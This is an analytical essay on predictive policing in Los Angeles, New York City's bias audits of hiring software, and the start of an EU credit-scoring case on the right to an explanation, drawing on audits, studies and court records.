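Here μ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime there, at time tᵢ. Each crime is expected to set off θ further crimes, and this effect fades at rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, the extra risk halves about every week. The model uses no information about individuals or their race.

LASER did use information about individuals. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours to be removed. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), a person got five points each for being a gang member, being on parole or probation, having any past arrest with a handgun, and having any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. In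 2017 the department changed the rules to give five points for every recent violent arrest and every recent incident with a gun. Pretrial risk scores weight facts by how well they predicted past defendants' behaviour, but the review gives no statistical basis for LASER's round-number points.

The 12 highest scorers in each police area were labelled "chronic offenders", regardless of how much crime the area had. Analysts could circulate a bulletin with a person's photograph, address and car details, and a warning that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Officers might then send the person a letter, visit their home or check whether they were complying with parole. LASER also marked out zones with a history of gun crime, where officers were told to spend their spare time on duty.

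### How patrols can produce their own forecasts

Both programmes relied on police records, which include only the crimes that police know about. Officers patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so they record offences there that would go unrecorded elsewhere. Software trained on those records treats the extra records as extra crime and sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they record more offences and skew the next forecast further.

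In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this idea on Oakland, California. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug use, which a national health survey measures. They combined the survey with an artificial population matching the city's real one to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, poor areas as in the rest of the city.

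Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second run, they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those records back in. The algorithm's predictions became steadily more concentrated in the places it had already chosen. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it was in any real city.

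PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, the researchers answered that they had chosen drugs because an independent measure existed, and that all police records are incomplete in uneven ways. PredPol's position is stronger for Los Angeles, because owners usually report a stolen car whether or not a patrol is nearby. The researchers' argument about police records applies more strongly to LASER, which gave points for gang labels and police contacts, both of which officers generate themselves.

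*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model how far such a loop can go. In the model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods. The urn holds a red ball for each past crime record in the first neighbourhood and a black ball for each in the second. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

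If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the mix of colours settles at a level that depends on luck and on the records the urn started with. The officer never learns that the crime rates are the same, because a day in one neighbourhood gives no information about the other. If the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. Ensign and colleagues wanted each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which here would be 48 and 52 per cent.

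They also tried the model on the Oakland data. One neighbourhood had 609 past records and another had 7, although estimated drug use in the second was only about a third lower. Matching patrols to drug use would have put 61 per cent of them in the first neighbourhood, but the model sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers go, brought the first neighbourhood's share closer to 61 per cent, but not all the way.

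The correction is to throw away some of the records from places that police visit often. For example, an officer who spends 900 of 1,000 days in neighbourhood A and the other 100 in neighbourhood B, and finds a crime on one visit in ten in each, would record about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
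| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The records now correctly show the two places as equal. A police department could apply this filter without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the filtered forecasts stayed close to the correct shares.

The correction assumes that officers who visit a neighbourhood find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warned that it might fail if they don't. It adjusts for how often officers visit, but it can't adjust for whom they choose to search there, and selective enforcement was a large part of the critics' complaint.

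PredPol's founders had their own evidence from a trial in three areas of Los Angeles. Crime was almost twice as likely in squares the software chose as in those the department's analysts chose. Patrols based on the software cut expected crime by 7.4 per cent, about twice the reduction from patrols based on the analysts' choices. A later study of the same trial found no significant difference between the two methods in the share of arrests that were of minorities. The Markup (2021) notes that this comparison was with human analysts. The analysts also worked from police records, so the result does not show how fair either method was.

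### What the inspector general found

In August 2018 the civilian commission that oversees the LAPD ordered its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review the programmes. The department stopped adding people to LASER's offender database the same month. Smith published his findings in March 2019.

The database listed 637 people. Of those with detailed scores, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun arrests. Some stations had ignored the points and picked people officers recommended, which seems to be why 112 people had a score of zero. Three of the eight stations that Smith's staff visited had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Officers usually failed to find the listed people they looked for, and nearly half the people had at most one update in their file. LASER was less intrusive for most of them than its language suggested, and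 it was hard to see what it could have achieved.

Of the people on the active list, 53 per cent were Latino and 31 per cent were black. The inspector general said this was close to the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime. According to MyNewsLA, coalition members had argued that parole and gang records are proxies for race. The comparison with arrests does not rebut their argument, because it checks one set of police records against another.

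Police cars that were out of service accounted for 51 per cent of the patrol hours logged in LASER zones, partly because three areas had drawn a zone around a police building. Of the two tracking systems for PredPol patrols, one recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area in a year and the other recorded 901. In January 2019 about 74 per cent of visits to PredPol squares lasted less than a minute, and the most visited square contained a police building. Violent crime fell by 5 per cent in LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 per cent outside them. In an earlier evaluation, a firm that had helped design LASER credited it with cutting homicides in one area from 36 to 16 in a year.

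Smith recommended reforming both programmes rather than ending them. He wanted written rules for choosing people for the offender list, a way for them to find out they were on it and appeal, and an end to minimum list lengths. He also wanted regular public reports and independent evaluations, and recommended leaving police buildings out of the target areas. The department was already drafting a narrower version of the offender list.

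### The coalition's case against reform

The coalition had set out its position in a 2018 report. Community Resource Hub's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018) summarises it as seeking no additional "transparency" or "oversight", because policing is "inherently violent and flawed by design". On that view, an appeals process for LASER would have made the programme easier to defend while officers kept doing the same work. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* extends the objection to laws that put the state in charge of regulating its own surveillance.

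The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition gives its most specific evidence in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, an essay for the LPE Project. According to the essay, when residents organised against LASER, the LAPD defended it by pointing to praise from the Vera Institute of Justice, a reform organisation. New York City passed a law in 2020 that had police write their own policies for surveillance technology, and within months its supporters called it weak. The head of another reform group privately told the LAPD that under the oversight law he proposed, "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected". These are better examples of legitimation than most critics offer, because they show officials using a reformer's approval or a reformer offering reassurance. However, they come from an opponent of the department, and a law that has blocked nothing permanently may still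 have changed what police asked for.

The essay's figures on LASER need more caution. It says that nearly half the people targeted were black but does not say which list it used. The inspector general found that 31 per cent of the people on the active list were black. The essay also reports that police killed six men and boys in or near LASER zones in six months of 2016, but this does not establish that LASER had sent those officers there.

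The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected reform less completely than its reports suggest. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that the coalition itself had asked the inspector general for a review. Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs* recounts that coalition members gathered police documents through records requests and sued when the department withheld them. In a June 2021 letter, the coalition complained that the inspector general had failed to carry out annual audits of a different surveillance programme. It was willing to use audits to expose a programme but would not accept a better-audited programme as the outcome. Deborah Raji and her co-authors had drawn a similar distinction for facial recognition, arguing that an audit can justify stopping a product but not using it.

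### Why the department stopped

Michel Moore, the chief of police, answered the review with a memo in April 2019. Police Magazine (2019) reported that he planned to scrap the offender list. Members of the commission then questioned whether the data-driven strategies worked, and the next day the department ended the rest of LASER. "We discontinued LASER because we want to reassess the data," the department's spokesman said, according to Government Technology. "It was inconsistent."

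Officials therefore gave the auditor's reason for ending LASER, not the coalition's. But the auditor had proposed repairs, and the department chose to stop after a campaign that had made the program a liability. Neither the audit nor the campaign alone seems enough to explain that decision. The audit might not have happened without the coalition, and Moore would then have had to concede the argument about racism or find another excuse for ending the program.

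PredPol lasted another year, until Moore ended it in April 2020. He blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget and did not say that the critics had been right. The company had supplied the software free in 2019, so he was presumably thinking of the price of a new contract.

### New names

In the same month, the department introduced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020) argued that it was the old approach with new terms. Hot spots were now called "micro geographic locations", and a section on "offender-based programs" still directed attention to people on parole or probation or with past convictions. The handbook also cited research produced with some of the people who had worked on LASER and PredPol.

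The coalition was right that data-driven patrols continued. The inspector general had reported a year earlier that the department intended to move to "precision policing", so the successor was under way before LASER ended. But the department did give up LASER's points list and PredPol's daily squares, and officers no longer had a commercial forecast to cite. Moore had ended both programs by his own decision, so he and his successors were free to start something similar. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of predictive policing, banned it by law in June 2020, and the European Union has since banned some kinds of individual crime prediction.

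PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". The coalition's essay describes emails that the law professor Andrew Ferguson sent in 2019, a month after LASER ended, to an LAPD deputy chief and the product manager of a rival forecasting tool. He suggested that they turn to police accountability. He wrote that the rival's product would not need to work differently, "but it would be just pitched differently". There is no sign that PredPol acted on his advice, but its rebranding was much like what he had proposed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, bought Geolitica's technology.

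### Whether the forecasts came true

In October 2023 the journalists who had studied PredPol's bias two years earlier published a test of its accuracy. They compared 23,631 of its 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. A police captain told them the department had hardly used the software and had dropped it.

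This result is compatible with the founders' trial in Los Angeles. Few crimes happen on any one block in any one shift, so forecasts can be right twice as often as an analyst's and still be wrong nearly every time. Plainfield is also much smaller than Los Angeles, and the forecasts there covered different crimes. But a police chief deciding whether to pay for the product needs to know how often its forecasts are right, as well as how they compare with an analyst's, because each failed forecast takes up some of an officer's time.

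Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people on both sides of AI policy debates too readily assume that systems work. Some products attempt a task that nobody can do, such as reading criminality from a face. Others have engineering faults, break down once in use, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. Critics who warn that a system is all-seeing can end up repeating its seller's claims. Raji and colleagues want regulators to ask first whether a product does what its maker says, which consumer protection and product liability law already cover.

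Los Angeles shows why this question is useful to people who want a system gone. Commissioners who would never have voted to abolish the police could ask what 138,498 logged hours in LASER zones had achieved, and the department had no good answer. It could end the program without admitting to discrimination. But a department that drops a tool because the data were inconsistent can come back with better data, a weakness Kevin Haggerty also saw in the campaign against surveillance cameras. The coalition would have opposed even a forecast that was always right, and the evidence that ended LASER did not support that position.

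### What leads institutions to abandon an algorithm

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 campaigns against algorithms, including PredPol. Institutions had abandoned 24 of the systems, most of them by choice rather than because a court or law required it. The campaigns tended to go through the same stages, though often out of order. Someone discovered the system or its harm, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the owner responded and then decided whether to repair or drop the system. Many owners tried a repair first.

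Several things made abandonment quicker. Owners responded sooner to criticism that spread widely or reached the press. Consumer products such as chatbots were abandoned faster than systems that governments used on people who often did not know about them. Stand-alone tools were easier to drop than those that other work depended on. When a court threw out Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, for example, officials had to scramble to find a new process. Johnson and colleagues call large outside audits "highly effective", but their main example is Gender Shades, whose influence on the facial recognition bans is less certain than they suggest. Banning a system through a new law took much less time than suing under existing laws.

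*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 disputes and puts more weight on how hard it would be for the institution to give in. British officials dropped the exam-grading algorithm within days of the protests, partly because they could use teachers' grades instead. Google kept a cloud contract with the Israeli government despite its employees' protests, because the contract did not let it withdraw its services and it had business reasons to stay. By this reasoning, PredPol was easy to give up, because Los Angeles already had crime analysts and the police department could manage without the software.

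Both studies chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so they don't show how often campaigns succeed, and they include little about officials' private reasons. Johnson and colleagues also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so PredPol qualified while it still had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of them previously undisclosed. Every ban they found applied to using an algorithm and none to developing one, so a company that lost one city's contract could still sell its product to other cities.

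## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Employers that get hundreds of applications for a job often let software decide which ones a person will read. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, such tools now exist for almost every stage of hiring, from finding candidates to scoring their résumés and interviews. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a law requiring bias audits of these commercial products. Before then, the company selling the software decided whether to have an audit, what the auditor would examine and how to announce the result.

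### HireVue's voluntary audit

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software for video interviews and also offered to score the recordings, partly by analysing applicants' faces. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that only about 20 per cent of customers used the scoring, while the rest had people watch the videos. The privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, which claimed to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC (2021) argued that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

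On 12 January 2021, HireVue announced that it was dropping facial analysis. It also released the results of an audit by ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm. HireVue (2021) quoted the auditors' conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) deals only with HireVue's ready-made assessments for students and people early in their careers. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, from SHRM, an association of personnel managers, carried a clarification that the auditors had examined one representative use, not all of the company's algorithms. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) asked whether audits like this one reduce bias or are "simply good PR". In a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted, Alex Engler pointed out that a company paying for an audit can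 withhold its data and models, or refuse to widen the scope.

This came close to audit-washing, more because of the announcement than the audit. ORCAA stated the audit's scope plainly and described how HireVue was responding to the findings. But HireVue had paid for the work and controlled how most people first heard of it. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, was open about the purpose in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). "People have concerns around what we're doing," he said. "We want to ease their concerns."

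### What the law requires

Companies have less of this freedom under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and each group's results.

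Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, and must tell them which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but under the city's rules the employer does not have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

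All these duties fall on employers, although most employers rent the software from vendors, who hold the code and much of the data. An employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, so most of these audits are second-party, like HireVue's.

The law covers fewer tools than its text suggests. The council applied it to software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool meets that description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight and two interviews 30 per cent each, but not one that gives the same software's score and a single interview 50 per cent each. Each employer works out for itself whether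 it is covered.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Lara Groves and colleagues that traces this definition partly to industry lobbying. Groves and colleagues also found that lobbying helped to keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the law, so the audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Some late changes made the final rules stricter by widening the definition of machine learning and requiring auditors to report how many applicants they had left out because their sex or race was unknown.

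### What an impact ratio can hide

The audit consists mainly of one calculation. To get a group's impact ratio, the auditor divides its selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That just meets the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American regulators. A lower ratio suggests adverse impact, meaning the practice screens out one group much more than another.

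Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that hiring software must meet. In a hypothetical example in the city's rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio is 0.47 for white men and 0.33 for Asian women. The law would let this employer publish those figures and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

A tool can also pass on sex and on race separately but fail for a combination of the two. In another of the city's examples, the ratio for women is 0.98 and no racial group's is below 0.84. But the tool selected only 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because small groups' ratios are so unstable, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per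 cent of the data, as Native American women do here. Leaving these ratios out is statistically sensible, but it removes the law's main measure for the groups with the fewest applicants.

Averages across jobs can hide a larger problem. Suppose one vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
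| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 (white) |
| Finance | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 (black) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 (black) |

An auditor who looks only at the combined figures will find almost no gap, but black applicants for the finance job do much worse than white ones. The city's rules allow auditors to pool data this way, even across several employers.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could report equal rates above the median and still give most of its interviews to one group.

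The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers. Choosing applicants by lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives one reason vendors still aim for the four-fifths rule. In an American discrimination case, the employer has to justify a test, usually by showing that it is valid for the job, only if the other side first establishes adverse impact. A vendor that keeps its ratios above 0.8 spares its customers most of that trouble. Software that measures nothing useful can therefore keep rejecting people, as long as it rejects every group at a similar rate. HireVue's voluntary effort was better in this respect because the company also commissioned a separate evaluation of validity, which Local Law 144 does not require.

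### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 employers that had published an audit and 13 that had published a notice; only 11 employers had published both.

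The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such tool, or may have given its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent their notices by email, or hidden a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply, had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the audit requirement had the effect of a ban on its use of them there.

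Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, whereas an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of at most about $550,000 a year, and only if the city discovers the tool.

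Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours making a larger collection. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this is consistent with the earlier study, but it means that low ratios were common even among the audits that companies were willing to publish.

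Many of these figures are also uncertain, because in 83 per cent of the audits some applicants' race or sex was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all the applicants with missing details belonged to one group. If *a* known members of the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

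s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x)

In one of the city's sample tables, the tool selects 170 of 390 black applicants, and the sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. If all 250 were black, the true selection rate for black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, depending on how many of the 250 the tool selected. Their impact ratio, which the table gives as 0.84, could then be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios they could check and found that 70 per cent might really be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28 per cent if the applicants with missing data have the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

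Some audits hardly tested the software. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random-number generator. In other cases it was unclear whose applicants the auditor had studied. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same analyses, so a reader could not tell how the software had treated applicants to any one of them. Companies still made large claims. HireVue had quoted its auditor, but another vendor itself wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

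### Two years of enforcement

The department that wrote the rules also enforces them, relying mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that 75 per cent of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

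According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, very few people had complained, and the department had not checked whether the helpline was losing complaints. The department had also made too little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help it judge whether a tool fell under the law. Even if the helpline worked perfectly, applicants who do not know that software rejected them would have no reason to call.

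The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the consultants Timko and Schmidt told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and had produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it had an interest in employers expecting stronger enforcement. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In late August 2026 Cunningham and Witt still wrote only that enforcement would tighten if the department kept its promises.

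A newer measure, New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It does not change the audit rules for other employers.

### Tools that pass on average

Stricter enforcement of the present rules would not solve the problem of pooled data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem on a large scale in records from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play short online games. For each job, the employer picks at least 50 people who already do it. The software learns to distinguish how they play from how random people in the vendor's database play, then recommends applicants who play like the employees. The company tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it. Like HireVue, it had also paid for outside scrutiny, and the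 researchers confirmed that it had trained the seven models they inspected to avoid adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could not edit or veto their work. Across all the applications, the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of black applicants. This gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

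They then tested each position separately and counted an adverse impact only if the software recommended a group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the difference was statistically significant. By this test, the software had an adverse impact on black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

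The records predate enforcement of Local Law 144, and only about 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the test, and Bommasani and colleagues did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. But the city's audits are supposed to detect adverse impact, and an audit of this vendor's pooled data would have missed it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, which is already the approach in American employment guidelines.

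The researchers also found a harm that even an audit of each position would miss. The vendor keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so a person whose style of play suits few of its models has the same disadvantage with every employer that uses the product. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4 per cent for all ten, more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to large American companies, the rejections appeared independent.

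An impact ratio cannot detect this harm because it compares groups, and the people whom the software shuts out may come from any of them. The harm arises because many employers depend on one vendor. This critique is structural in the sense used here, and it comes from researchers doing a technical audit.

### The case against relying on audits

Shortly before New York began enforcement, the AI Now Institute made a broader objection to audits in *Moving Beyond Audits* (2023). It argued that audits impose a procedure but forbid nothing, so companies can treat them as a cost of doing business. Microsoft, Google and other companies were already building their own auditing tools. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called binding rules premature and supported voluntary frameworks. There was also no agreement on which harms auditors should look for.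 The institute feared that audits were displacing definite rules. It preferred inspections by regulators enforcing such rules, as when Australia's competition authority examined the algorithm behind the travel website Trivago.

New York's experience supports most of this argument but not the claim about displacement. The bill's sponsor, Laurie Cumbo, proposed disclosure and audits from the start, so the audit requirement did not replace a ban. The institute also saw value in some audits, and credited work by outsiders, such as Gender Shades and ProPublica's investigations, with galvanising campaigns against harmful systems.

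Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance about a harmful system. European law, for instance, requires large online platforms to commission audits but left the method open, and the accounting firm Deloitte proposed to apply its own method.

Some of the best evidence of audit-washing comes from American crime laboratories. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five published audits conducted under a standard for testing software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample. The standard's developers wanted each laboratory to find out when the software fails and to restrict its use to avoid those failures. All five audits could pass as compliant, because the standard requires laboratories to "address"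 or "consider" many things without specifying how much testing that takes. None of the five set limits on the software based on the failures observed. Laboratories still cite compliance when they ask judges to admit the results as evidence, and at least one court has counted it in their favour. This is more direct evidence that audits legitimise software than anything from New York, where nobody knows whether an employer has kept a tool because of its audit.

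### Audits with consequences

Reformers can answer that these audits failed because employers faced no consequences for bad results. In 2024 Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed AI audits by regulators, journalists, academics, campaigners, law firms and consultants. They found that only some of the audits had led to accountability, and attributed the difference to the audits' design and institutional setting. Kun (2025) writes in *Can AI be Accountable?*, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Local Law 144 sets a penalty for employers that do not publish an audit, though the city has hardly used it, and sets no penalty for employers whose audit shows a large disparity.

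*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a different kind of audit in Buenos Aires. Two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system, which officials could lawfully use only to find people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, experts examined the system under a court order and documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The system was then ruled unconstitutional. No hiring auditor in New York has all three of the advantages these experts had: a clear rule to test against, access ordered by a court, and a court that could act on their findings.

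Cases like this are rare in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia, where Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published external audits and assessments of working AI systems in a decade. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of money more than a lack of skill, because no regulator or major funder requires audits and so nobody pays for them. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from that requirement.

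Eticas's experience suggests that funding alone would not be enough. It audited a Latin American government's system for scoring 3.9 million children for welfare risks, and found that in practice the system detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but it has never been published. An audit of a national service that matches job seekers with vacancies also remains unpublished. It is hard to argue that audits crowd out stronger measures in countries that have hardly any audits. But these two reports had the same weakness as HireVue's, because the people who commissioned them could decide what the public learned.

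### Making the outcome unlawful

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois employers commit a civil rights violation if their use of AI in hiring, promotion or similar decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, but it does not require an audit. Employers must tell people that they use AI, though Cunningham and Witt report that in June the state postponed its detailed rules on how to do so.

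In Illinois, by contrast, the hypothetical employer's impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women on its "culture fit" score would be evidence of a violation, and publishing the figure would be no defence. But someone would still have to discover the disparity, which takes the kind of data an auditor uses and a rejected applicant does not have.

Lawsuits are a slow way to get the data. Derek Mobley, a black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections by employers that used its products, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. The judge has ruled that the law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Local Law 144, by contrast, does not apply to vendors. Three years after Mobley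 sued, the judge was still considering whether claims under Californian law could proceed.

State laws of this kind have become more important because federal policy has changed. New York's system relied partly on employers' fear that federal regulators would act on a bad audit. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against holding employers liable for unintended disparities. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the order's effect on employment law remained unclear.

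A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 combines elements of both approaches. Employers will have to tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and where its data come from. They will not need an audit, but they will not be able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that software made the decision. A court or the state's human rights commission may, however, consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to test their software before anyone sues, and the court or commission, rather than the employer, will judge the quality of the test.

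## The right to an explanation in European credit scoring

New York's bias audits describe groups of applicants, so they don't show why the software rejected a particular person. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives individuals rights over automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that these rights include a right to an explanation. How much this kind of technical fix helps depends on whether the explanation is true and what the person can do with it.

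### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had carried out the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her what the GDPR calls "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company went to court, arguing that trade secret protection meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

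The company had told CK very little, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the company had broken the law. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and in 2022 a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice exactly what information the company had to give her.

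The Vienna court had already put that question to an expert, who wanted CK to have the personal data the company had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

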